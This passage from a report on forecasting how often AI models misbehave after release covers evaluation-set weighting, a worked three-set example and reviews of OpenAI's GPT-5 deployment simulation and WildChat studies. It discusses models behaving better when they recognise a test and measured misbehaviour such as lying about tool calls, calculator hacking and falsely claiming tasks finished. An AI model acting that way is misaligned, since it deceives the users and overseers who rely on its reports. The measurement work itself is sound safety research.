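where $g$ is 1 for a harmful output. They sample from the unsafe model, grade the outputs and weight each harmful one by the ratio of the two probabilities. Both models report these probabilities, so the weights are exact, whereas an evaluator who reweights inputs usually has to estimate them. To keep the weights from varying too much, Angell and colleagues can blend the two models or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

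Testing each prompt only once can miss most of this risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful prompts when it always chose its most probable next token. When it answered each prompt 10,000 times with normal random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Importance sampling matched these brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples could be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

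But the deployed rate also depends on how often users send each prompt, so an accurate $m(x)$ for a few prompts isn't enough to forecast it. Small changes in wording can greatly change $m(x)$. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful prompt 25 times without trying to get around the target model's safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. An evaluator therefore needs many prompts, weighted to match deployment, and many outputs for each.

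The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor usually can't use it on a commercial model. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single-turn prompts and models that don't reason before answering. They suggest modelling the safe prompts that real users send and estimating how often these lead to misbehaviour, but leave this to future work.

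## Ranking the candidate sets, with a worked example

An evaluator with several candidate sets should rank them by how far wrong each one's forecast is likely to be. Distance from deployment and effective sample size are easier to calculate, but either can put the sets in a different order from the expected error. The ranking takes seven steps:

1. Fix the goal: the kind of misbehaviour, the grader, and whether the forecast concerns a level, a direction of change or an order of models.
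2. Drop any set that lacks a kind of input found in deployment, or add the missing inputs.
3. Decide whether to forecast from a set's raw misbehaviour rate or its weighted rate.
4. Estimate the error of each option from its bias and its sampling error. The previous model's rates can serve as planning values, meaning stand-ins for the new model's unknown rates.
5. Mark down sets on which the model may behave differently than in deployment.
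6. Check whether a pool of several sets would do better than the best single one.
7. Write the forecast down before release.

### Three candidate sets

Suppose a company is about to release a chat assistant that can use tools. The evaluator sorts inputs into routine chat, tool use and sensitive requests, and each category has the same misbehaviour rate in every candidate set as in deployment. Per 100,000 inputs, the new model misbehaves 10 times in routine chat, 200 times in tool use and 1,000 times on sensitive requests. The previous model's rates were 10, 100 and 1,500. The evaluator knows the previous model's rates and each category's share of deployment inputs, but not the new model's rates. Each candidate set has 10,000 inputs.

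| Collection | Routine chat | Tool use | Sensitive requests | Previous model's rate per 100,000 | New model's rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 80% | 18% | 2% | 56 | 64 |
| Set 1 | 95% | 2% | 3% | 56.5 | 43.5 |
| Set 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 125 | 145 |
| Set 3 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 931 | 661 |

Set 1's raw rate is closest to the deployed rate, but it falls from one model to the next while the deployed rate rises. Someone who only needs the direction of change would do better with set 2, although its raw rate is more than twice the deployed rate.

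All three sets also need the same grader. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) scored 13 open models' answers to the prompts from five safety benchmarks, using all five benchmarks' graders on every set of prompts. Changing the grader moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points against 9.9), though they call this suggestive because they had so few models. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own grader marked 97% of answers unsafe, while JailbreakBench's grader marked about 12%. Published rates for two sets may therefore differ because their graders differ.

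All three sets in the example contain every category, so the evaluator can keep them all. Set 1 comes close to failing because it has only 200 tool-use items. Without those, its weighted rate would leave out tool use, which accounts for 36 of the 64 cases per 100,000 in deployment. Adding items to a set can take much less work than replacing it. If the evaluator added 1,000 tool-use items to set 1, the error of its weighted forecast would fall from about 59 to 27 per 100,000.

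### Raw or weighted rates

For a set with $n$ items, the expected squared errors of the raw and weighted forecasts are

$$E_{\text{raw}}^2 = (r_k-r_Q)^2 + \frac{r_k(1-r_k)}{n}, \qquad E_{\text{weighted}}^2 = \frac1n\left[\sum_g \frac{Q(g)^2}{P_k(g)}\,m_g - r_Q^2\right].$$

The raw forecast has a bias that more items can't reduce. With exact weights, the weighted forecast has only sampling error. Taking square roots gives the typical errors below, per 100,000.

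| | Total variation distance | Raw bias | Raw error | Weighted error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.16 | −20.5 | 29 | 59 | 4,300 |
| Set 2 | 0.30 | +81 | 89 | 19 | 7,400 |
| Set 3 | 0.70 | +597 | 602 | 29 | 1,500 |

The sets rank 1, 2, 3 when used raw, which matches their order by distance, and 2, 3, 1 after weighting. Set 1 drops to last because its 200 tool-use items should produce only 0.4 cases of misbehaviour on average. About two times in three they produce none, and the forecast is too low. When they produce one, its weight of 9 adds 90 per 100,000 to the forecast. Set 2 should produce about nine cases of misbehaviour in tool use and five on sensitive requests, which is enough for a rough estimate of each rate.

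Set 3 is weakest on routine chat, where its 1,000 items each have a weight of 8. This matters less than set 1's shortage of tool-use items because the AI rarely misbehaves in routine chat.

For set 1, weighting doubles the error. It removes a bias of 20.5 but adds more sampling error than that. Weighting would reduce the error only if the set had more than about 72,000 items. So the best way to use a set can depend on its size. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about online experiments, in which companies use a short-term metric in place of a long-term outcome. The best metric depends on the experiment's sample size, because a noisy metric with little bias is more useful in a large experiment.

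Ranking the sets by effective sample size gives the order 2, 1, 3, which matches neither column of errors. To match set 2's weighted error by sampling from deployment, the evaluator would need about 18,000 inputs, not the 7,400 that its effective sample size suggests. Matching set 3 would take about 7,400 inputs, and matching set 1 about 1,900. Effective sample size doesn't account for where misbehaviour occurs, so it doesn't reflect the benefit of set 2's many tool-use items, and set 3's shortage of harmless chat lowers it sharply.

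Image classification offers some evidence against choosing by distance, though it comes from choosing models rather than evaluation sets. In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) adapted classifiers to new kinds of image and tested 15 ways of picking the best version without labels for the new images. Picking by the distance MMD gave an average accuracy of 51.6%, compared with 65.6% for picking by accuracy on the original labelled images and 69.9% for the best possible choice.

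### Planning values

Before release, the evaluator has to calculate these errors from the previous model's rates. This gives weighted errors of 43, 18 and 28 per 100,000 for sets 1, 2 and 3. These values are slightly wrong, but they rank the sets correctly.

The raw error of set 1 is harder to predict. Its bias is only +0.5 under the previous model's rates, but −20.5 under the new model's. The predicted bias was small because set 1 has too little tool use and too many sensitive requests, which caused two larger errors that happened to cancel. They stopped cancelling when the new model got worse at tool use and better at sensitive requests. Weighted errors change less because they grow roughly with the square root of the rates, so tripling every rate would increase them by a factor of only about 1.7.

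Rates do change that much between real models. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 turns. It therefore helps to check how large an error in the planning values would change the ranking. In the example, set 3 would fall behind set 1 if the new model misbehaved more than about 55 times per 100,000 in routine chat, rather than the planning value of 10.

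A planning value of zero would wrongly imply that a category needs no testing. Williams and colleagues avoid zeros in their forecasts by estimating the rate as $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$ when $K$ of $N$ items are cases. A category with no cases in 1,000 items gets a rate of about 50 per 100,000.

If there is no earlier model, a second model can supply the planning values. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a surrogate model to predict the tested model's loss on each input, and the evaluator samples more inputs where the predicted loss is high. *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (Yu, Zhai and Sra, 2019) instead gives algorithms that estimate how much results vary within each category during the evaluation and adjust the sampling to match.

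### The best mix of inputs

The previous section's rule for the best share of each kind of input follows from the same calculation, and it shows what an ideal set would contain. Let $a_g$ be the share of category $g$ in the test, $q_g$ its share in deployment and $\sigma_g=\sqrt{m_g(1-m_g)}$ the standard deviation of a single graded result. If the evaluator fixes the number of items in each category, the variance of the weighted forecast is

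$$V(a)=\frac1n\sum_g\frac{q_g^2\sigma_g^2}{a_g}.$$

The shares add up to 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\sum_g\frac{q_g^2\sigma_g^2}{a_g} = \left(\sum_g\frac{q_g^2\sigma_g^2}{a_g}\right)\left(\sum_g a_g\right)\;\ge\;\left(\sum_g q_g\sigma_g\right)^2,$$

with equality when $a_g$ is proportional to $q_g\sigma_g$. In the example, $q_g\sigma_g$ is $0.80\times0.0100=0.0080$ for routine chat, $0.18\times0.0447=0.0080$ for tool use and $0.02\times0.0995=0.0020$ for sensitive requests. The best mix is therefore about 44%, 45% and 11%.

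With 10,000 items, this mix gives an error of 18.0 per 100,000. Set 2's mix of 50%, 45% and 5% gives 18.7, so building a new set would gain little. The evaluator doesn't need accurate planning values either. Planning with the previous model's rates would lead to a mix of about 50%, 35% and 15%, which gives an error of 18.4 on the new model.

Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation, and *Efficient Estimation and Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings* (2020) refers to Jerzy Neyman's work of 1934. The usual alternative is proportional allocation, which gives each category the same share of the test as it has in deployment. According to *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), dividing inputs into categories can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, and Neyman allocation sometimes improves on proportional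 allocation. For rare misbehaviour, nearly all the benefit comes from Neyman's rule. In the example, a random sample of deployment has an error of 25.3, and proportional allocation only lowers it to 25.2 because most of the uncertainty is about which inputs within a category produce misbehaviour, and proportional allocation barely reduces that uncertainty.

The rule also extends to evaluations with two graders. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) considers a cheap grader that scores every output and an expensive one that checks some of them. Inputs on which the graders tend to disagree should make up a larger share of the test. The paper derives this result but leaves experiments to future work.

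### If the model recognises set 3 as a test

So far, the model has behaved the same in every set. Now suppose it recognises set 3 as a test and behaves better, so that its misbehaviour rates there fall to 10, 100 and 200 per 100,000. Set 3's weighted forecast is then

$$0.80\times10+0.18\times100+0.02\times200=30 \text{ per 100,000},$$

less than half the deployed rate of 64. The weights are still 8, 0.6 and 0.033, because they depend only on the inputs, and the effective sample size is still 1,500. The apparent standard error even falls slightly, from 29 to 27, because the set now contains fewer cases of misbehaviour.

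Including the bias raises set 3's typical error from 29 to 44. That is still better than set 1's 59, because sampling error is large with only 10,000 items. But with 100,000 items in each set, set 3's error would be 35 and set 1's only 19. The larger the sets, the more outcome shift matters relative to sampling error.

An evaluator can't know the size of this bias before release but can add a plausible value to the error estimate. For example, if recognising the test might halve every rate, the bias would be −32 per 100,000. Because this value is a judgement, it's better to report the ranking both with and without it.

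### Pooling sets

Combining sets with different weaknesses can reduce the weighted error. Half of set 1 and half of set 3 together contain 10,000 items, of which 52.5% are routine chat, 16% tool use and 31.5% sensitive requests. The combined set's weighted error is 23 per 100,000, compared with 59 for set 1 and 29 for set 3, because set 1 adds the routine chat that set 3 lacks and set 3 adds tool use.

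Pooling the items before weighting them is usually better than averaging the weighted forecasts. Pooling all 30,000 items by category gives an error of about 11.5 per 100,000. The best average of the three weighted forecasts has an error of 15.3 per 100,000, because set 1's few tool-use items still get a large weight in its own forecast.

Pooling assumes that the misbehaviour rate in each category is the same in every set, and the results may contradict this. If the model recognises set 3 as a test, the evaluator can expect to find about 5 cases in set 2's 500 sensitive requests but only about 12 in set 3's 6,000. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference. Set 3's sensitive requests could also have a lower rate because they are milder, in which case the evaluator should add a feature to the input record. Either way, the evaluator shouldn't pool the two groups as they are.

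### Writing the forecast down

An evaluator who has already seen deployment results can almost always find a set that would have predicted them. The evaluator should therefore record the forecast before seeing any results, along with the grader, the categories, the period for measuring the deployed rate and the rule for scoring the forecast. Williams and colleagues registered all of these for GPT-5.4, with a measurement period of 7 to 21 days after release. They later improved their simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

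Registration also makes mistakes easier to assess. The team had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This error made their method look better in comparison with assuming that rates would stay the same. They discovered it after seeing the outcomes, and report the comparison at each stage so readers can see what the corrections changed.

The scoring rule affects which forecasts look good. For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues score a forecast $p$ against $K$ cases in $N$ turns by

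$$-\big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

which is lowest on average for someone who forecasts the true rate. For rare misbehaviour, forecasting $c$ times the observed rate costs an extra $K(c-1-\ln c)$. A forecast that is twice too high therefore costs about 1.6 times as much as one that is twice too low. The cost also grows with $K$, so common kinds of misbehaviour dominate the average. Multiplicative error treats over- and underestimates alike and gives rare kinds of misbehaviour equal importance. A safety team that worries most about underestimates might prefer a third rule, but it has to choose one before seeing the results.

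### Ranking sets by how well they tracked earlier models

A developer with graded results from several earlier models could also rank sets by how closely their misbehaviour rates followed the deployed rates. This method doesn't require covariate shift, but the relation between the two rates has to stay the same from model to model. For example, if a set's rate is always ten times the deployed rate, the evaluator can divide it by ten to predict the deployed rate exactly, even if the model behaves differently in the test.

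The idea has a well-known precedent in machine learning. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and compared each one's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on data from a different source. They first applied the probit transformation $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In this report's notation, the relation they looked for is

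$$\Phi^{-1}(r_Q)\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(r_k).$$

For many pairs of datasets, the line fitted almost perfectly. It explained 99.7% of the variation for 1,060 models on two versions of a standard image collection, and 98.4% for 162 models on satellite images from different years. Accuracy was often much lower on the new data, but by a predictable amount.

There were exceptions from the start. Among models that detected tumours in tissue samples with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found groups of models in the same tissue data for which higher accuracy at familiar hospitals went with lower accuracy at the new one. They also found inverse relations, to some extent, in four of five other datasets.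 Models can learn cues that help at one hospital and mislead at another, such as differences in staining. The inverse relation disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only models trained for the same length of time, which suggests that earlier studies missed it because their models were too similar. A developer's past releases may also be too similar to reveal an inverse relation, since each had to pass much the same safety tests.

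A strong overall correlation can also hide the opposite relation within part of the data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,800 models that read chest X-rays. Across models, accuracy on images from familiar hospitals had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on images from a new hospital. But on 55,000 of the 71,433 new images, the correlation was −0.60. The researchers used an algorithm to search for images with this pattern, then tested the result on models not used in the search. Similarly, an evaluation set could track the overall misbehaviour rate well across AI models but correlate negatively with the rate in tool use.

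Other work adds reasons for caution:

- *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that errors in the training labels can turn a positive relation into a negative one.
- *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that the relation between groups can be curved, and that a method which relies on the line would overestimate accuracy when models use misleading cues.
- *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the line is common partly because popular benchmarks leave out the harmful kinds of shift.

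Tracking can fail even under covariate shift if the category rates don't rise and fall together. In the three-set example, set 3's raw rate fell by 29% from the previous model to the new one while the deployed rate rose by 14%.

Capability scores tend to move together. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected the scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. Five benchmark scores were enough to predict a model's others with a median error of 3.9 points out of 100. That is accurate enough to decide whether to run another maths test, but not to forecast rare misbehaviour. It also isn't clear that rates of different kinds of misbehaviour move together this closely, because developers often fix one kind at a time.

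### Too few models

The biggest practical problem is the small number of earlier models. Suppose a set's scores are unrelated to the deployed rates and both vary roughly normally. With three models, the correlation will still exceed 0.9 about 14% of the time, so an evaluator who tries five such sets has a 54% chance of finding at least one with a correlation that high. With four models, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, and the chance for five sets is still 23%.

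Williams and colleagues' figures for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 look like this. All four models gave some unsafe answers to the hard prompts in each of seven categories of disallowed content. On logarithmic scales, the correlations between those results and the deployed rates are 0.97 for self-harm, 0.73 for violence, 0.67 for sexual content involving minors, 0.16 for hate, 0.10 for harassment, −0.19 for other sexual content and −0.76 for violent wrongdoing. Someone choosing by past correlation would trust the hard prompts on self-harm, but the deployed self-harm rate ranged only from 3.7 to 5.6 per 100,000.

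A fitted line adds further uncertainty. With three models, only one degree of freedom is left for estimating the scatter around the line, so a 95% prediction interval extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction. The multiplier is still 4.3 with four models and falls to about 2 with many. Williams and colleagues' three-model line for non-violent wrongdoing forecast 0.7 per 100,000, when the actual rate was 11.4. Salaudeen and colleagues needed 610 models in one dataset and 1,010 in another before an extra model changed the correlation by less than 1%. That is a strict standard, but no developer has released anything like that many models.

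Researchers who choose metrics for online experiments correct for noise even though they have more data. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* uses a statistical model to separate real variation between past experiments from sampling error. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026), which draws on 262 experiments, points out that an observed correlation reflects both a real relation and sampling errors that the two measurements share. Shared errors could also affect evaluation sets if some of the hard prompts come from the same conversations the developer used to measure an earlier model's deployed rate.

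An evaluator with only a few earlier models can still check each set's forecasts without fitting a line, by comparing the set's weighted rate for each earlier release with the deployed rate. If a set's forecasts were always too low by more than sampling error can explain, the likely causes are outcome shift, a feature missing from the input record or wrong deployment shares, and the evaluator has good reason to rank that set lower.

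## How evaluation sets have fared against real releases

OpenAI's study of deployment simulation, which covers four releases in the GPT-5 series, is the fullest test of evaluation sets against real misbehaviour rates. Recent traffic predicted large changes in misbehaviour better than hard prompts did, and gave more accurate rates than old public conversations. But for GPT-5.4, recent traffic was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, and its largest error had little to do with the choice of inputs.

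### The GPT-5 forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They forecast each new model's misbehaviour rates from conversations with an earlier model. They simulated only one response per conversation because more responses didn't noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

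The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool call. GPT-5 graded both the simulated and the real responses, using the same instructions before and after release.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026 and its revised, post-release forecasts on 20 April, a day before it first looked at the real rates.

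OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median multiplicative error of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. On logarithmic scales, the 60 forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates. Much of that correlation comes from some categories being far more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the real rates have a correlation of 0.88 with the simulated rates and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's real rates.

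### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI's set of hard prompts, Challenging Prompts, covers nine of the categories of disallowed content. Across three changes of model, this gives 27 cases in which a rate could rise or fall. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them.

| Changes in the real rate | Recent traffic right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 20 | 16 |
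| 13 large changes | 12 | 7 |
| All 24 outside extremism | 17 | 16 |
| 10 large changes outside extremism | 9 | 7 |

The last two rows show how much the results depend on one category, extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the hard extremism prompts, so those prompts wrongly predicted no change all three times. This is a real weakness, because a set on which every model scores perfectly can't detect a change. But the simulation's success on extremism is also fragile. Its forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 rests on only two or three cases, and OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

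The other two large changes on which the sources differed were in violent wrongdoing. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to hard prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. This may be because GPT-5.1 handled the hardest requests worse and ordinary ones better. Neither source showed the large rise in sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

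The hard-prompt results also changed between publications. The study used figures from GPT-5.4's system card, in which GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of the prompts about hate. GPT-5.5's system card puts GPT-5.2's figure at 7.3%, while GPT-5.4's is still 5.7%. With the newer figures, the hard prompts would have shown hateful content becoming less common, when the real rate more than doubled. The same reversal occurs for sexual content involving minors. The hard prompts would then have correctly predicted only 5 of the 13 large changes and 14 of all 27. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and can vary.

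Prompts chosen because old models failed on them can also make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI acknowledges this in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Attacker models wrote them to beat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse fewer of them than GPT-6 Astra.

### Turning hard-prompt scores into rates

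To convert hard-prompt scores into deployed rates, Williams and colleagues fitted the line mentioned in the first section. For each category, it has the form

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta,$$

where $x$ is a model's unsafe share on the hard prompts and $q$ is its deployed rate. If $\alpha=1$, doubling the unsafe share doubles the predicted rate. The table compares the line's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simulation and with GPT-5.2's real rate, all per 100,000 turns.

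| Category | Real GPT-5.4 rate | Simulation | Hard-prompt line | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
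| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The fitted line predicted reasonably well in most categories and very poorly in two. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, whereas the earlier models had failed on 7.7% to 16.3% of them, so the forecast was an extrapolation far outside the range used to fit the line. For extremism, every model's unsafe share was zero, which left almost nothing to fit the line to.

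The simulation was more accurate than the line in six of the nine categories. Williams and colleagues used a sign-flip test to check whether its average advantage could be luck. If neither method were better, each category's difference would be equally likely to favour either. Nine categories allow 512 ways to assign the signs, and 24 of them give the simulation an average advantage at least as large as the observed one, so $p = 24/512 \approx 0.047$.

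This result is not confirmatory, because the team corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The results changed a lot between versions:

| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | Simulation better than hard-prompt line | Simulation better than previous rates |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) |
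| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) |

The only forecasts made before release did not significantly beat either baseline.

### Recent traffic against the previous model's rates

Predicting that rates won't change from the previous model is a surprisingly strong baseline. Across 20 categories, the simulation and GPT-5.2's real rates both predicted GPT-5.4's real rates with a median multiplicative error of about 1.5. The simulation was within a factor of two in 15 categories, and GPT-5.2's rates were in 13. However, the simulation's worst error was about 21-fold, compared with about 5-fold for GPT-5.2's rates.

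The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast. The simulation also predicted 127 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000; the real rate was 322, and the previous rate was 268. These two errors hurt its score most under the registered scoring rule, which gives more weight to common misbehaviour. Its biggest success was in predicting lies about tools, which rose from 65 per 100,000 to 207, close to the 198 it predicted.

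OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation forecast the new rates more accurately than the previous rates did in 8 of those categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. Focusing on large changes favours the simulation, because a forecast that reuses the previous rate is wrong by exactly the amount that the rate changed. Nobody knows before release which categories will change this much.

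The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that the simulation got the direction of large changes right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. It omitted two weaker results: the simulation failed to beat the previous rates overall, and its accuracy on large changes was 84% when all tracked categories were included.

The simulation can still warn a developer that a new model is worse, which the previous rates can't do because they always forecast no change. For someone deciding whether to release a model, a noisy warning about lying may be more useful than a slightly better average score.

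### Separating changed inputs from a changed environment

To find out why the simulation went wrong, Williams and colleagues used the rerun of GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations mentioned earlier. Let $\hat r(A,B)$ be the simulated rate for model $A$ on conversations with model $B$, and $r(A)$ the real rate for model $A$. The forecast's error then splits into two ratios:

$$\frac{\hat r(5.4,\,5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{\hat r(5.4,\,5.2)}{\hat r(5.4,\,5.4)} \times \frac{\hat r(5.4,\,5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

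The first ratio compares two simulations of the same model that differ only in their conversations. The second compares a simulation with real deployment, using conversations from the same period for both, so it captures differences between the simulated environment and the real product. The two ratios can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The conversations therefore account for at most a factor of 2.5 of the 21-fold error in calculator hacking, and the environment accounts for at least a factor of 8. Calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, so a poor copy of the product would plausibly distort it.

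The first ratio can be read as the effect of covariate shift and the second as the effect of outcome shift, though Williams and colleagues don't use these terms. This reading depends on what the input record includes. If the record ends with the user's message, unrealistic tool responses cause outcome shift, but if it includes those responses, part of the mismatch counts as covariate shift. Either way, an evaluator who had compared only users' conversations would have missed the main cause of the largest errors.

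The choice of input conversations seems to have mattered more for the previous release, GPT-5.2. The study gives two simulated rates for it in each category of disallowed content, apparently one from conversations with GPT-5.1 and one from GPT-5.2's own. For violent wrongdoing, the real rate was 24.9 per 100,000, and the simulated rates were 6.2 on the older conversations and 26.2 on GPT-5.2's own. For sexual content, the real rate was 88.7, and the simulated rates were 37.8 and 100.3. GPT-5.2's own conversations gave the better estimate in all nine categories, with a median error of about 1.2 compared with 1.9. For GPT-5.1, the model's own conversations gave the better estimate in only five of the nine. So the 2.5-fold limit for GPT-5.4 may not hold for other releases.

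If the environment distorts the old and new models' rates by the same factor, an evaluator can remove the distortion by using the simulation only to predict the relative change:

$$\text{forecast} = r(5.2)\times\frac{\hat r(5.4,\,5.2)}{\hat r(5.2,\,5.2)}.$$

For harassment, this gives $56.0 \times 36.5/37.6 \approx 54$ per 100,000, much closer to the real 63.4 than the simulation's 36.5. Across the nine categories in the table, the median error is about 1.25, compared with 1.5 for the simulation and 1.4 for the previous rates. But this calculation uses known outcomes, and the adjusted forecast is more accurate than the plain simulation in only four of the nine categories. The improvement is therefore unproven, though the method is promising enough to register in advance for the next release.

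### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

WildChat's average error across three releases was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. The models and graders were the same, so most of the difference probably comes from the conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined WildChat in more detail. They had five models (o3 and the four GPT-5 models) write new final responses to about 100,000 conversations. They graded the responses for 19 categories of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those in real traffic. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The predictions can separate common failures from very rare ones, but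 if the forecast is 20 per 100,000, the real rate could easily be 5 or 80.

The results were more encouraging for comparing models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category by WildChat rate and by real rate. The average rank correlation across 18 categories was 0.57, which would be very unlikely by chance. WildChat also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to the real one, even though the original conversations came from models released years earlier. Old inputs can therefore expose a new kind of failure, provided they trigger it.

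WildChat did worst on the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times larger there than in the other categories. That figure is hard to interpret because they also give an average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two figures must use different kinds of average, and a few enormous errors may account for the larger one. WildChat's poor result on these categories is unsurprising, since its conversations are mostly short and rarely involve agents. About 67% of those sampled had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where agent tasks are much less common than in a coding product such as Codex, so the study doesn't show how well WildChat would predict the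 behaviour of dedicated agents.

Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to judge whether a model knew it was unsure, the error roughly tripled.

If a developer publishes the real rates for its current model, an auditor may not need WildChat to forecast the next model's rates. GPT-5.2's rates, used as forecasts for GPT-5.4, were off by a factor of about 1.8 on average. Public conversations are most useful when no such rates exist, or when the auditor wants to compare models from different companies.

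### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers, using their answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer was misaligned in any way, without a fixed list of categories. They compared the results with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool that uses invented conversations to test models for serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. For the 11 models with both scores, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

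This is surprising because the inputs are very different. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations but don't know which is right. One is that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also applies when the stakes are high. The more cautious one is that common failures, such as making things up or complying too readily, largely determine Petri's overall score. WildChat would then agree with Petri without measuring the serious risks that Petri is meant to find.

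The agreement may also reflect large differences between models of different ages. If one model is safer than another on every kind of input, any mix of inputs will rank the two correctly.

We can learn little from the comparison about forecasting deployed rates, because it includes no real traffic from the other companies. The judge was also an OpenAI model, which might have favoured OpenAI's own products. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

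### Forecasts for later releases

OpenAI still publishes simulations, but changes in its methods have made them hard to check. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI published forecasts based on GPT-5.4's traffic and warned that they were sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the simulation had since changed so much that nobody could fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates.

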